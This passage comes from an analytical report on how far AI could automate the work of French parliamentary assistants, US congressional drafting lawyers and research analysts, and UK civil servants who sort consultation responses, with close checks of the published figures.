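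Four of the reductions are for tasks that depend on other people: organising events, following committees, keeping up contacts and running a team. The panel thought AI could prepare lists, notes and reminders for these tasks but could not earn a mayor's trust or settle a dispute within the office.

The panel had a different reason for lowering the rating for communications content and social media posts from 70% to 50%. It accepted that AI could produce them, but held that a human must supervise and approve sensitive material that appears in a politician's name. The rating of what AI can do therefore partly reflects a legitimacy norm, and it could return to 70% without any improvement in the technology if deputies stopped caring who approved their posts. The norm gives assistants limited protection, because the deputy could approve the posts herself.

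The panel disagreed about speeches. One member proposed 90%, arguing that AI could learn a politician's style from past speeches and adapt it to a new occasion. The others kept 50% because speaking conditions vary and several people usually have a say in the text.

The 40% for amendments also depends on what a deputy wants from them. Nicolas Bonnet, a Green deputy, told the researchers that he has to defend each amendment in the chamber, so the text needs careful rereading. Denis Masséglia, from the centrist Ensemble group, uses AI for research and wording but says it will never write a whole amendment for him. But Rafaël Zoubidy-Royet, a former assistant, is sure that heavy use is spreading. He says that assistants get little training in legal drafting and that some deputies watch how they rank by number of amendments. A deputy who wants a high count has less reason to keep a careful drafter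 than one who expects to defend each amendment.

### Checking the headline

The study rates eleven of the twenty tasks (55%) as at least 50% automatable by AI. It misstates this in its main claim as "more than 50%", but four of the eleven score exactly 50%, and only seven tasks (35%) score higher. Public Sénat, the French Senate's television channel, repeated the study's wording.

The difference matters because at 50% on the scale, AI does nothing until a person approves, while above 50% the person has a limited time to veto the action or learns of it afterwards. The headline therefore groups tasks in which a human still approves every result with tasks that AI would largely do by itself.

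There is a similar problem with Bourgoin-Verdier and colleagues' claim that a quarter of the tasks are both largely automatable and present in more than half of the advertisements. The most common task appears in 118 of the 239 advertisements, which is just under half. The researchers seem to have compared the number of mentions with the number of advertisements, since five of the twenty tasks have a rating of at least 50% and more than 120 mentions.

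### Weighting the tasks by demand

A simple average of the ratings gives personnel management, with 5 mentions, the same weight as parliamentary work, with 221. A weighted average corrects for this by multiplying each rating by the task's mentions, adding the results and dividing by the total number of mentions. For example, the two monitoring tasks have 152 and 51 mentions and are both rated 80%, so together they contribute 203 × 0.8 = 162.4 to the sum. The calculation leaves out six mentions that fell outside the twenty task types.

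| Rating | Tasks | Mentions | Rating × mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Monitoring politics and legislation; monitoring media | 203 | 162.4 |
| 70% | Letters and calls; diary; research notes; accounts | 300 | 210.0 |
| 60% | Running the website and mailing lists | 47 | 28.2 |
| 50% | Communications content; social media posts; speeches; summaries of bills | 419 | 209.5 |
| 40% | Journalists; amendments and bills; personnel | 174 | 69.6 |
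| 30% | Parliamentary work; events and trips; team coordination | 381 | 114.3 |
| 20% | Contacts; constituency office; accompanying the politician | 99 | 19.8 |
| **Total** | | **1,623** | **813.8** |

The weighted mean is 50.1% (813.8 divided by 1,623) and the unweighted mean is 48.5%, so weighting hardly changes the result. Counting each task once per advertisement gives 51%. The panel had a larger effect, since the model's original ratings give a weighted mean of about 58%.

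Hardly any actual assistant has a job that matches the 50% mean. Suppose a deputy employs one person in Paris to manage the diary, answer letters and follow political news, and another in the constituency to run the office, organise events and keep up local contacts. With equal weights, the first job averages 73% and the second 23%. Their combined average is 48%, close to the mean for the occupation, but the deputy could automate most of the first job and little of the second.

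Like the score of Ms Hale's assistant, the mean does not show whether jobs will be lost. Bourgoin-Verdier and colleagues conclude that the profession cannot be replaced, because so much of the work depends on trust and personal contact, but teams could still shrink. French deputies already have few staff, however. The German Bundestag employs about three times as many assistants as the Assembly for a broadly similar number of members, so French offices probably have plenty of neglected work. One senator's assistant said that saving even an hour a day would be substantial and give him more time to meet people.

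### What deputies and assistants already do with AI

In March 2026 the Assemblée nationale sent a questionnaire about AI to its deputies and their assistants, about 2,600 people. One of its working groups published the results in May. It received 518 replies, 425 of them usable, and 85% of the usable replies came from people who use AI tools.

Of the 363 respondents who already used AI, the only ones asked how often, nearly half said they used it every day and 38% every week. As a share of all 425 usable replies, roughly 43% used it daily and 75% at least weekly. Bourgoin-Verdier and colleagues, who had the results before publication, describe the respondents as more than 518 assistants and infer that eight in ten use AI daily. But the respondents included deputies, and the eight in ten figure counts weekly users as daily users. Four out of five people did not reply to the questionnaire,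 and those who did were probably more interested in AI than the rest.

Of the 363 users, 61% used AI to reword emails and letters, 53% to summarise documents and 43% to search the internet. Only 3% used it to manage an inbox or a diary, although the panel rated both the diary and the handling of letters at 70%. A tool that sorts a deputy's inbox has to read private letters from voters and confidential material from companies. The Assembly does not yet supply deputies and assistants with a secure AI tool, and it expects to offer Microsoft's Copilot no earlier than the end of 2027. Confidentiality therefore protects some of the assistants' office work for now, but a secure tool would remove most of that protection.

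A legitimacy norm may protect deputies' letters to citizens for longer. The Assembly's digital service interviewed 14 deputies and 13 assistants in 2026, and one of them warned of great difficulties if deputies told citizens that AI was handling their requests. Others already accept AI for batches of standard emails but rewrite personal letters and speeches to keep the deputy's own style. The warning concerns disclosure, so a deputy who kept quiet about using AI, as Councillor Rosário did in Porto Alegre, could avoid the difficulty until someone found out.

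The interviewees expected AI to change the work without reducing staff numbers. Some questionnaire respondents were less confident and asked for a guarantee against job cuts. One interviewee had often seen AI lead employers to ask for more senior people while the team stayed the same size. This is a single observation, but if the same happened in the Assembly, where 38% of assistants were under 29 in 2024, fewer beginners could be hired even if experienced assistants kept their jobs.

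The Assembly's officials work under stricter rules than the assistants do. A charter adopted in July 2025 lets them use AI on public information but forbids using it on internal data unless the Assembly supplies the tool. Officials also remain fully responsible for any text they hand over. For deputies and their assistants, the working group proposed only a collection of advice. In a March 2025 survey of 400 officials, 39% of the 173 who replied used AI. The charter cannot explain why this figure is lower than the one in the other survey, taken a year later, because it had not yet been adopted when the officials were surveyed.

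Automating the assistants' drafting could also make more work for these officials. The French Constitution gives members of parliament and the government the right to propose amendments and sets no limit on the number. The working group expects AI to make mass filing much more likely and wants the Assembly to consider new rules of procedure. The officials have begun to automate their own work too. One of their tools writes one-sentence summaries of sixty amendments a minute, and another is meant to group identical amendments for an official to check. A deputy could soon file AI-written amendments that the rapporteur, the deputy who steers the bill through the chamber, first sees as AI-written summaries.

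### Legislators and policy staff on an international scale

The French researchers took their method from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) scored how exposed occupations worldwide are to automation. They asked 1,640 workers in Poland to rate tasks from their own field, had experts review the ratings, and used an AI model to extend the results to a standard international list of occupations. Each task has a score from 0 to 1, and an occupation's score is the mean of its tasks' scores.

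Legislators score 0.31, in the lowest category, "not exposed". Policy administration professionals, who develop and analyse policy, score 0.42 and count as minimally exposed. Administrative and executive secretaries score 0.54, in the second-highest of the six categories. The list has no separate entry for parliamentary assistants, whose work combines policy and secretarial tasks.

The order fits the thesis, since the decision-maker is least exposed, but legitimacy norms do not explain it. Actors also score 0.31, though nobody expects them to answer for public decisions. Like other measures of automation exposure, the index covers only what AI can do with a standard list of tasks, not what the rules allow. Even so, the gap between legislators and secretaries is wider than the comparison of Ms Hale with her assistant suggested, possibly because the standard list gives little weight to the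 letters and speeches that fill a legislator's day.

The 0.31 and 0.42 figures can't be compared directly with the French 50%, because the French scale measures how much control a human gives up. According to eTrade for all's *New ILO brief explains what AI exposure indicators reveal about jobs*, exposure measures also rely on fixed descriptions of current tasks and on subjective assumptions, and don't consider whether automation would be profitable.

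### An AI rated AI, and mentions are not hours

The French ratings began as a language model's estimates of what AI can do, and nobody tested the model on a real inbox or bill. Officials at the French Senate do try commercial models on about ten legal questions, and they say that early error rates of 50% have fallen so far that mistakes are becoming hard to find. The ILO also used AI to produce its scores, but it first collected ratings from more than 1,600 workers. The French panel had five members, who started from the model's figures. People who revise a number tend to stay close to it, so the thirteen ratings that the panel left unchanged are weak evidence that it would have chosen them independently.

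The advertisements came from one website and were mostly for junior posts, so they provide little evidence about the work of a deputy's chief of staff. They also list what employers ask for, which may differ from how assistants spend the day.

Handling letters, emails and calls shows how large that difference could be. It accounts for 131 of the 1,623 mentions (8%), but Bourgoin-Verdier and colleagues estimate that it takes up nearly one full-time post in each team, or about a third of the hours in a team of three. The other nineteen tasks have a weighted mean of 48.4%. If letters and calls take a third of the time at 70%, and the other tasks share the rest in proportion to their mentions, the mean rises from 50% to about 56%. That figure depends on the researchers' estimate of nearly one post, which they don't support with a record of hours.

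## Drafting lawyers and research analysts in the US Congress

Officials in the French Assembly have to process whatever deputies and their assistants file, even if AI wrote it. Drafting lawyers in the U.S. House of Representatives are in much the same position. Their office, the Office of the Legislative Counsel, drafts bills for members. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, gives members research and writes the public summaries of their bills. AI has so far taken over very little of the work in either office, and the drafting office has grown, although no rule requires a human to draft or summarise a bill. If legitimacy norms leave advisers exposed, we would expect AI to be taking over more of this work.

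### A check that members may skip

The lawyers turn a member's idea into statutory language, for either party, and leave the choice of policy to the member. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, the office head's April 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, describes their workload. During the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), the office prepared 21,484 amendments and 30,494 bills, almost three bills for each of the 10,564 that members introduced. With the 68 attorneys it had in 2024, that comes to about 760 texts per lawyer over the two years, or three every two working days.

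Most of the growth in legislation came before chatbots. House members introduced 6,536 bills in the 2015–2016 Congress and 9,709 in the 2021–2022 Congress, which ended weeks after ChatGPT appeared. To keep up, the office grew from 47 attorneys in 2018 to 73 in April 2025, but their average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1.

Members rely on these lawyers and analysts to check bills because few members closely read the texts they vote on. The defence bill for 2025 entered the House at 1,008 pages, and members then adopted 338 amendments. Hardly anyone who voted on the final 1,484-page text could have checked how its provisions fitted together.

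This assurance is optional, however. By April 2025 the office had set up a "formatting only" track, in which its lawyers will format a client's existing text without any legal review. Burke explained that proposals serve various legitimate goals and that not all clients want a full review. A bill meant mainly to make a point may not need one. But a member could also use this track for a chatbot's draft and introduce a bill that looks like any other, although no lawyer has considered what it would do.

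### Errors in AI-written bills

In August 2026 Politico reported that staff and outside groups were sending bills written with Claude and ChatGPT to the House office that drafts legislation. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarises the report, which drew on interviews with eight current and former officials. Someone who had advised the office on technology said its lawyers spent longer fixing such drafts than they would have spent writing the bills themselves.

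The errors tend to be small and easy to miss. Wade Ballou, who ran the office from 2016 to 2024, said AI would miss the difference between a tax credit, a tax deduction, a tax exclusion and a grant. A credit reduces the tax someone owes, a deduction or exclusion reduces their taxable income, and a grant pays them whether or not they owe tax. Public schools pay no income tax, so if Ms Hale's bill offered them a tax credit for testing their water, it could read well and still give most of them nothing, unless it also let them claim the credit in cash.

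Definitions cause similar trouble. A bill that defines "state" as the fifty states can unintentionally exclude Washington, D.C. and tribal nations from a programme. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, was most worried about wrong references to existing statutes, which he expects to introduce thousands of "bugs" into the law.

Politico's central claim about time came from one anonymous adviser, and nobody has published a measurement. Burke, whose office then had 78 attorneys, was more cautious in testimony in March 2026. He wrote that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload" in the near term, which is a forecast. He added that text from outside the office, whether written by a human or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. Trade associations were sending in drafts long before chatbots, so part of the problem is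 that people who are not drafters write the text. Politico found no entirely AI-written bill that had been voted on in either chamber.

Congressional staff use AI, though they don't like to discuss it. Four who work on drafting told Politico that it was becoming routine in the House, and one said it still felt taboo. In June 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna submitted an amendment summary that contained the phrase "Claude responded". She replied that "most staff" use AI, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026), but denied using it for the amendment itself. The Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, has been more open. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) describes a tool the group built to generate legislation that complies with the Byrd Rule, a Senate rule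 that limits certain budget bills to provisions with a budgetary effect.

### Why cheap drafts need more checking

A staffer can get thirty pages from a chatbot in a few minutes, but a lawyer still needs hours to read them. Repairing that draft could take longer than writing one, because it may leave open policy questions that the office used to settle before drafting. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned committee staff about their policy choices and the alternatives before writing the text. Those conversations would have covered whether the money should be a credit or a grant.

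A lawyer who receives a finished draft has to work backwards from the text to what the member wanted. If it says "credit", she cannot tell whether the member chose a credit or an AI model supplied the word, so she has to ask. She must also check every clause that nobody requested and trace every citation. This way of working predates AI. In the mid-1990s, the tax-writing committee began requiring legislative language before its drafting meetings, and outside groups came to supply more of it.

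Suppose a bill takes the office ten hours if the member brings an idea and twelve if she brings an AI draft. If a quarter of requests arrive as AI drafts, the average rises to 10.5 hours, which is 5% more work for the same number of requests. If easier drafting also prompts 10% more requests, the total rises by about 15%. The office needs more lawyers in either case. But if better models cut the time for an AI draft to eight hours, the average would fall to 9.5, and the workload would grow only if requests rose by more than about 5%. The extra demand for lawyers to check drafts therefore depends partly on the AI drafts being poor.

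The office's published figures show that requests rose 5.7% over the first thirteen months of the Congress that began in January 2025, to 23,239 from 21,979 in the same months of the previous Congress. Politico cited a 72% rise, but that covers only the first 60 days (5,623 requests against 3,271). Over the remaining months, requests were about 6% lower than in the previous Congress (17,616 against 18,708). A government shutdown in October and November 2025 probably explains some of the fall. Any extra burden from AI must so far lie mostly in the hours spent on each request, which these figures do not measure.

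Burke described a "training bottleneck", in which the lawyers who know an area of law best also have to train newcomers to it. If those lawyers spend their time repairing AI drafts, the office may be slower to train people who can spot a wrong definition.

### What the lawyers may use themselves

The drafting office's lawyers have less freedom to use AI than the people who send them drafts. Charlotte Lee, a designer who has worked on the House's software, told Politico that the lawyers "can't use" commercially available AI and called the arrangement incongruous. The ban is not complete. A speaker at a House hearing in December 2025 said that Microsoft Copilot licences would be available to every member, committee and support office from January, and a group in the drafting office is evaluating it for tasks such as legal research.

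The restriction therefore seems to concern which products the House has approved more than whether a machine may help to draft. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation told appropriators in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the House often takes more than a year to authorise a new tool. That delay protects the lawyers' work for reasons unrelated to its quality or legitimacy.

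The lawyers already rely on a different kind of AI for one expert task. The House's Comparative Print Suite shows how a bill would change the existing U.S. Code, the compilation of federal statutes. Roll Call's *Confused by Congress bills* (2019) reports that a House official described a comparison tool of this kind as "about 90 percent there", and the drafting lawyers had to check its results at the time. Hershowitz says the present tool returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence, so the lawyers know which changes to work out by hand. A chatbot gives no such warning when it picks the wrong kind of tax relief.

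### Three thousand bill summaries

CRS has tested language models on its own work. Legis1, a congressional news service, reported in May 2026 that members had introduced more than 14,000 bills in the current Congress and that CRS had twelve people to summarise them. To keep up, each would have had to finish more than three summaries every working day. Thousands of bills have no summary, or got one too late to be useful.

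On 25 June 2026 the director of CRS, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration that the service had used six products based on language models to summarise about 1,000 bills. Staff reviewed the resulting 3,000 summaries, and fewer than 3% met the standard for publication.

The result comes from products much older than those available in 2026. First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match* reports that, according to Donfried's written testimony, CRS ran the tests in the 2024 fiscal year, from October 2023 to September 2024, using free versions of popular platforms. Other accounts describe testing over two years, but an earlier hearing supports the written date. FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries* quotes Donfried's predecessor, Robert Newlen, as saying in March 2024 that CRS was looking at five models for bill summaries. Donfried does not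 seem to have named the six products. For more than half of that fiscal year, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a model from 2022.

Fewer than 90 summaries passed, so even the best of the six products would have done badly. If each product wrote 500 and one earned every pass, more than 80% of that product's summaries still failed.

A summary had to be accurate, coherent, relevant and objective. It also had to explain how the bill would change existing law, which Donfried said makes the task harder than it looks. A bill may simply replace one word in a statute, so a summary of the bill's text alone would leave out its effect.

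CRS has not reported how many summaries failed on each of the four criteria, and the combined failure rate of 97% could hide large differences between them. If each summary had a 40% chance of meeting each criterion, and the chances were independent, only 2.6% would meet all four. In practice a weak summary probably fails on several criteria at once, which would make the share that failed on accuracy higher than the 60% in this example. The share with factual errors could therefore be close to 97% or well below it. Some failures may have been matters of house style, such as emphasis or order, which an editor could fix quickly. There is also no figure for how many first drafts by CRS's own analysts would pass the same review.

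Accuracy has been a problem elsewhere at the Library. Newlen, by then Acting Librarian of Congress, told senators in May 2026 that a commercial AI legal research tool had "repeatedly failed" in a CRS trial because it invented material and miscited cases.

### What CRS asked Congress for

After the trial, CRS stopped asking AI for whole summaries and divided the work into steps. It has identified seven uses for AI in those steps, including picking out the bills heading for a vote so that analysts can summarize those first. Donfried expects these uses to let the current staff publish many more summaries. CRS asked for a recurring $1.6 million to strengthen its work on AI and hire five data scientists and developers. The Library separately asked for $5.4 million for a secure platform for developing models with legislative data (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research,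 Librarian Says* (2026)). Congress may not pay for much of this. The House version of the 2027 spending bill mostly leaves out such investments, according to First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By*, and the full House had not voted on it by 30 July (Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026)).

Members' offices are already using AI. In an opening statement published by the Committee on House Administration, its chairman, Bryan Steil, praised a tool built by Representative Keith Self's staff. It summarises bills, recommends House floor strategy and drafts a regulatory impact statement, for less than a dollar a run. If offices find its work good enough, CRS could lose readers to AI while its analysts still write every summary by hand.

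### Necessary checkers or weak models

Both offices may have kept their work because Congress needs an impartial checker who can answer for mistakes. Donfried described the service's values, including objectivity and confidentiality, as a promise to members. Both parties have to trust the same summary, and neither would trust one written by the other side's software. As more members use tools built by their own party's staff, a neutral source becomes more useful. Representative Joe Morelle, the committee's senior Democrat, said that AI should "never, ever replace" CRS analysts.

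Accountability is a reason to keep a human who signs off on summaries and an institution that both parties trust, but it does not require twelve people to write the summaries. If a published summary is wrong, the committee can question the director, whether analysts wrote it or a machine wrote it and one analyst approved it. Representative Norma Torres told Politico that responsibility for a bill rests with members and their staff and "cannot be outsourced to a chatbot". A member could meet that responsibility without consulting a drafting lawyer.

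The other explanation is that the offices keep the work because AI is not yet good enough, in which case the protection will weaken as models improve. CRS's conduct fits this explanation better. Newlen said in 2024 that he hoped to introduce AI summaries soon so that staff could spend more time on analysis, and CRS gave up only when the results were poor. If CRS had believed that a human must write summaries, it would have had no reason to test 3,000 machine-written ones. In excerpts published by the Committee on House Administration, Donfried said that training a model on legislative data would prepare the service for "producing bill summaries". She advised members to consult CRS before a chatbot because she lacked confidence in AI's accuracy.

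Some of the resistance would probably continue even if models improved. Newlen told appropriators that CRS could not risk a single hallucination or bad citation, and Wilson objected that no AI system can meet that standard. No group of lawyers can meet it either, so if CRS insists on perfection from software but accepts occasional errors from its analysts, the difference is partly a legitimacy norm in the form of an accuracy rule. It could also be reasonable caution, since analysts usually know when they are unsure of a citation, while a chatbot may state a false one as fluently as a true one.

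Evidence about newer models is thin. George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok on a single bill to reform defence purchasing and called the resulting notes and summaries promising. It did not compare them with CRS's work in a blind test. The errors Politico reported are more recent than the CRS trial, but they came from staff and outside groups, and it is not known which models they used or how carefully.

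### Evidence that would separate the two

A blind trial with 2026 models would test the accuracy explanation directly. CRS could take a few hundred recent bills and get two first drafts of a summary for each, one from an analyst and one from a current model with access to the U.S. Code and the CRS style guide. Reviewers who did not know the source of each draft would record how serious each error was and how long it took to correct. They would also score each criterion separately, to show whether a draft misled readers or only broke the house style.

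If 80% of human drafts and 75% of machine drafts passed, the trial would need about 1,100 drafts of each kind to detect the difference reliably, or fewer if reviewers compared drafts of the same bill. That is feasible for a service that has already reviewed 3,000. According to Legis1, CRS plans a twelve-month comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot in the 2027 fiscal year. It could include the blind stage in that comparison.

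A second stage would measure the legitimacy norm. Reviewers would score another set of drafts, each labeled as written by a person or a machine, with some labels deliberately wrong. If the same text scored lower under a machine label, the reviewers would be objecting to its source. Members could do the same exercise, since they have to trust the result. The strongest evidence would be what CRS did if machine drafts matched human ones. If it kept its analysts writing first drafts, the need for human authorship would be real, and if it moved them to checking, the accuracy explanation would have been right about the writing.

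The drafting office needs a different experiment, because nobody is proposing to replace its lawyers entirely with AI. It could randomly assign incoming requests to two groups, with lawyers seeing the staffer's AI draft in one and only a description of the idea in the other. Timing both groups would test the claim that repairing an AI draft takes longer than writing a new one, and a second lawyer could count the errors left in each finished bill. The office would have to repeat the trial as models change.

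Members' requests would provide evidence of why they use the office's lawyers, without an experiment. The office knows how many clients ask for formatting only. If that share rises as AI drafts improve, members were using the lawyers mainly for competent text and will do without them once they can get it elsewhere. If members keep asking for full review of drafts that rarely need correction, they value having a human lawyer look at the bill, and the office's work is safer than its lack of legal protection suggests.

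## Civil servants: sorting consultation responses and drafting rules

The Congressional Research Service tried AI on its bill summaries and then went back to its analysts. British departments have had more success using AI to summarize public comments on proposed policies. A department usually publishes its plans and invites comments, and some consultations attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials or hired consultants read the responses, list the recurring points, called themes, and record which themes each response contains. Voters hold the minister responsible for the policy and seldom ask who sorted the responses, so the thesis predicts that AI will take over this work.

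### How Consult sorts responses

The Incubator for AI, a team of government engineers in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built a tool called Consult to sort consultation responses. According to a description DSIT published in May 2025, Consult sends a series of instructions to a large language model, at that time OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model first labels each answer to a consultation question as for or against the proposal. It then lists the themes in each batch of answers, merges the lists, and rewords the themes so that none of them takes a side. In a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, one theme might be "freedom of choice". Finally, the model assigns each answer all the themes that apply.

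Officials can change the model's list of themes before it assigns them to responses. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) studied the first live use of the tool, in a Scottish consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The officials split a single theme on "protected characteristics", the traits covered by discrimination law, into one for each characteristic. They found this stage tiring, and it got no easier as they went on. After checking the results, they thought they should have trusted the model's original themes more.

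### The water review

The government's main example is a 2025 review of the water industry in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Those 22 hours amount to about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts cannot have read them all. At the 23 seconds that Scottish reviewers typically spent on each answer, they would have checked about 3,400.

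The responses were also less varied than one would expect from 50,114 submissions. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, reported that 48,345 (96%) came through four campaigns. It excluded 4,146 of these from its main analysis because they did not follow its questionnaire. The Commission's policy experts individually read the long documents sent by water companies, regulators and environmental groups.

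Automation therefore went furthest with the opinions of ordinary people. The older method could treat them less fairly. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), which covers a separate tool that the department developed with the Alan Turing Institute, notes that human analysts sometimes read only a sample of the responses to a large consultation. Members of the public may get more attention from a tool that processes every response than they did before.

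### How often the tool and the reviewers agree

The evaluations compare Consult with human reviewers using an F1 score, which runs from 0 (no themes in common) to 1 (identical themes). If a reviewer assigns the themes "cost" and "safety" to an answer and Consult assigns only "cost", Consult's recall is 0.5 because it found half of the reviewer's themes. Its precision is 1 because the reviewer also assigned its only theme. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 ÷ (1/0.5 + 1/1), or 0.67. The evaluators average the scores over all the answers.

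In the largest evaluation, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to a consultation on health and disability benefits. The table shows its scores alongside those from the other two live consultations.

| Responses | Consult and a reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | not measured |
| Water review | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups) | 0.74 |
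| Benefits, main responses | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Benefits, campaign responses, first phase | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Benefits, campaign responses, second phase | 0.86 | not measured |

In the water and main benefits results, Consult agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. But the Scottish and benefits reviewers saw Consult's themes before choosing their own, and they may have accepted some they would not have thought of. Still, they changed the themes for 40% of the Scottish answers and 27% of the benefits answers. In the Department for Transport's tests, its tool scored 0.75 against people who had sorted the answers without seeing its results, and 0.93 when reviewers corrected its results. The two tests used different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

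Another weakness of the benefits comparison is that its figures come from different phases. The 0.71 for two reviewers comes from the first phase, and the 0.82 for Consult comes from the second, after policy experts had given further feedback on the themes. Clearer themes would probably have increased agreement between two reviewers as well. For the campaign responses, the Incubator for AI gave both figures for the first phase, and Consult scored slightly lower than the two reviewers.

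The government also announced that in the water review Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult, which had two chances to match. If agreement means assigning identical themes, a third group of people that matched each expert group 55% of the time would have matched at least one of them between 55% and 77.5% of the time, depending on how often all three groups agreed. Consult still did better, but its lead over such a group may be as small as five percentage points.

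Average scores also don't show how Consult treats unusual points. In the Scottish consultation, Consult could label an answer "Other" if the answer made a relevant point that was missing from the list. Consult used the label 47 times, and the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where a reviewer added "Other", Consult had labelled the answer "No Reason Given". A person with an original objection could therefore be recorded as giving no reason. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes, and most of the missing points had been on a longer list that Consult produced and then condensed.

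Makinson and colleagues consider such differences minor because they hardly changed the ranking of themes, which they describe as the main influence on policy recommendations. But a consultation is not a vote, so one engineer who explains why a proposed pipe standard is unsafe should count for more than three hundred people who want lower bills. The Department for Transport's tool looks for rare themes as well as common ones, which seems better suited to consultations.

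### The 75,000 days

The UK government says in *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that Consult could save officials 75,000 days of manual analysis a year, based on about 500 consultations a year and £20 million in staff costs. That works out at 150 days per consultation and £267 per day. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes the £20 million as the estimated amount now spent on the process, so the 75,000 days seem to be all the time that goes into the analysis. Consult could save all of it only if officials spent no time revising themes or checking results.

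The Department for Transport expects its own tool to save 50% to 70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation. Saving the same share of 75,000 days would free 37,500 to 52,500 days, or roughly 170 to 240 full-time jobs at 220 working days a year. Departments often hire outside consultants for this work, at up to £100,000 per consultation, so not all of the lost work would be civil servants', and the consultants may lose theirs first.

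The government's evaluations and announcements about Consult report no job cuts. Few officials can use the tool yet, so large cuts would be surprising. In early September 2026 the Incubator for AI was testing it on a small number of live consultations, had stopped accepting new ones, and planned a wider rollout in 2027. The Scottish officials said they spent the time they saved working out what the responses meant for policy.

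### Whether someone must read every response

A legal duty could still protect some of this work. English courts expect ministers to consider consultation responses conscientiously before they decide. DSIT acknowledges legal concerns about how to use AI while making sure that all responses are "appropriately read and considered". If the courts held that a person must read the responses, that task would be protected. They might instead accept that a minister who answers for her staff's work may also rely on a machine's if somebody has checked it.

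Departments are already reducing the checks. Scottish officials reviewed every response because it was Consult's first live use. When the UK government announced the results in May 2025, it said Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reviewing each response, although they would always review the themes and how the tool had sorted responses. The Department for Transport treats a formal check of how its tool assigned themes as optional. It prefers staff to spend their time reviewing the list of themes and reading responses to find quotations that represent the main views.

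Some officials elsewhere have kept a stricter rule. The OECD describes a government that used AI to help summarise responses to a consultation on regulating AI in high-risk settings, but still had people read and check every one. That government had a particular reason to be careful because the consultation was about the risks of AI.

The British public may not insist on such a rule. In Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report*, 67% of a panel of 144 people agreed that Consult would benefit the consultation process. The panel had first discussed how Consult works and what could go wrong, so they knew more about it than most people whose responses it will sort. The Scottish reviewers also wanted to check fewer responses, but were not ready to trust the results with no human checks. That caution will matter more as more people use AI to write their responses.

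### Regulations drafted with AI

Civil servants also write the regulations that consultations are about. If Ms Hale's bill became law, a federal agency would probably have to decide how often schools must test their water, at which taps and by what method. In the United States, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule with its reasons, invites comments, and then publishes a final rule that answers the main objections. Staff write nearly all of this text, and the agency head or another authorised official signs it.

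Stokel-Walker, citing the investigative news organisation ProPublica, reports that Daniel Cohen, a lawyer at the U.S. Department of Transportation, described a plan to use Google's Gemini to speed up deregulation. Gemini's tasks would include drafting supporting text for new rules. The Department of Education is also experimenting with AI-assisted drafting, according to McQue.

Virginia has focused on existing rules. In July 2025 its governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a company founded that year, to help cut regulation by a third. The software scans regulations and guidance for text that an agency could streamline. Vulcan says the software can also draft proposed regulations with supporting citations.

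No rule requires a human to draft a regulation, but the law requires an agency to give adequate reasons for it. A court can strike down a regulation as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Stokel-Walker that officials who use AI to cut corners on procedure risk having their regulations struck down this way.

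The same standard applies when an agency repeals a rule. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against a Transportation Department agency that had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. A language model could easily contribute to the same kind of mistake. If staff asked it to justify a repeal, it might write a fluent case and leave out an alternative that the prompt didn't mention.

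Departments therefore have a practical reason to keep staff who know the evidence and can spot what is missing. That reason is weaker for rules that nobody is likely to challenge. Stokel-Walker's February 2026 article describes the Transportation Department's plan but mentions no published AI-drafted rule and no lawsuit over one. A lawsuit would probably concern the agency's reasons more than who wrote them, so the courts may never decide whether a human must draft a regulation.

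Some experts doubt that AI can do the drafting well. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told McQue that language models cannot supply the policy judgment that effective laws need. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington worries that models trained on existing laws will write new ones that are too similar. Better models could overcome Coglianese's objection, and perhaps Calo's.

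A tool that looks for rules to remove can find two agencies asking for the same form, but it may miss the reason for an old safety requirement, because the text may not mention the accident that led to it. An official who remembers the accident could object, if she still works there. New Zealand's drafting office has tried a more limited use of AI, to write first drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill.

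### Changes in the US federal workforce

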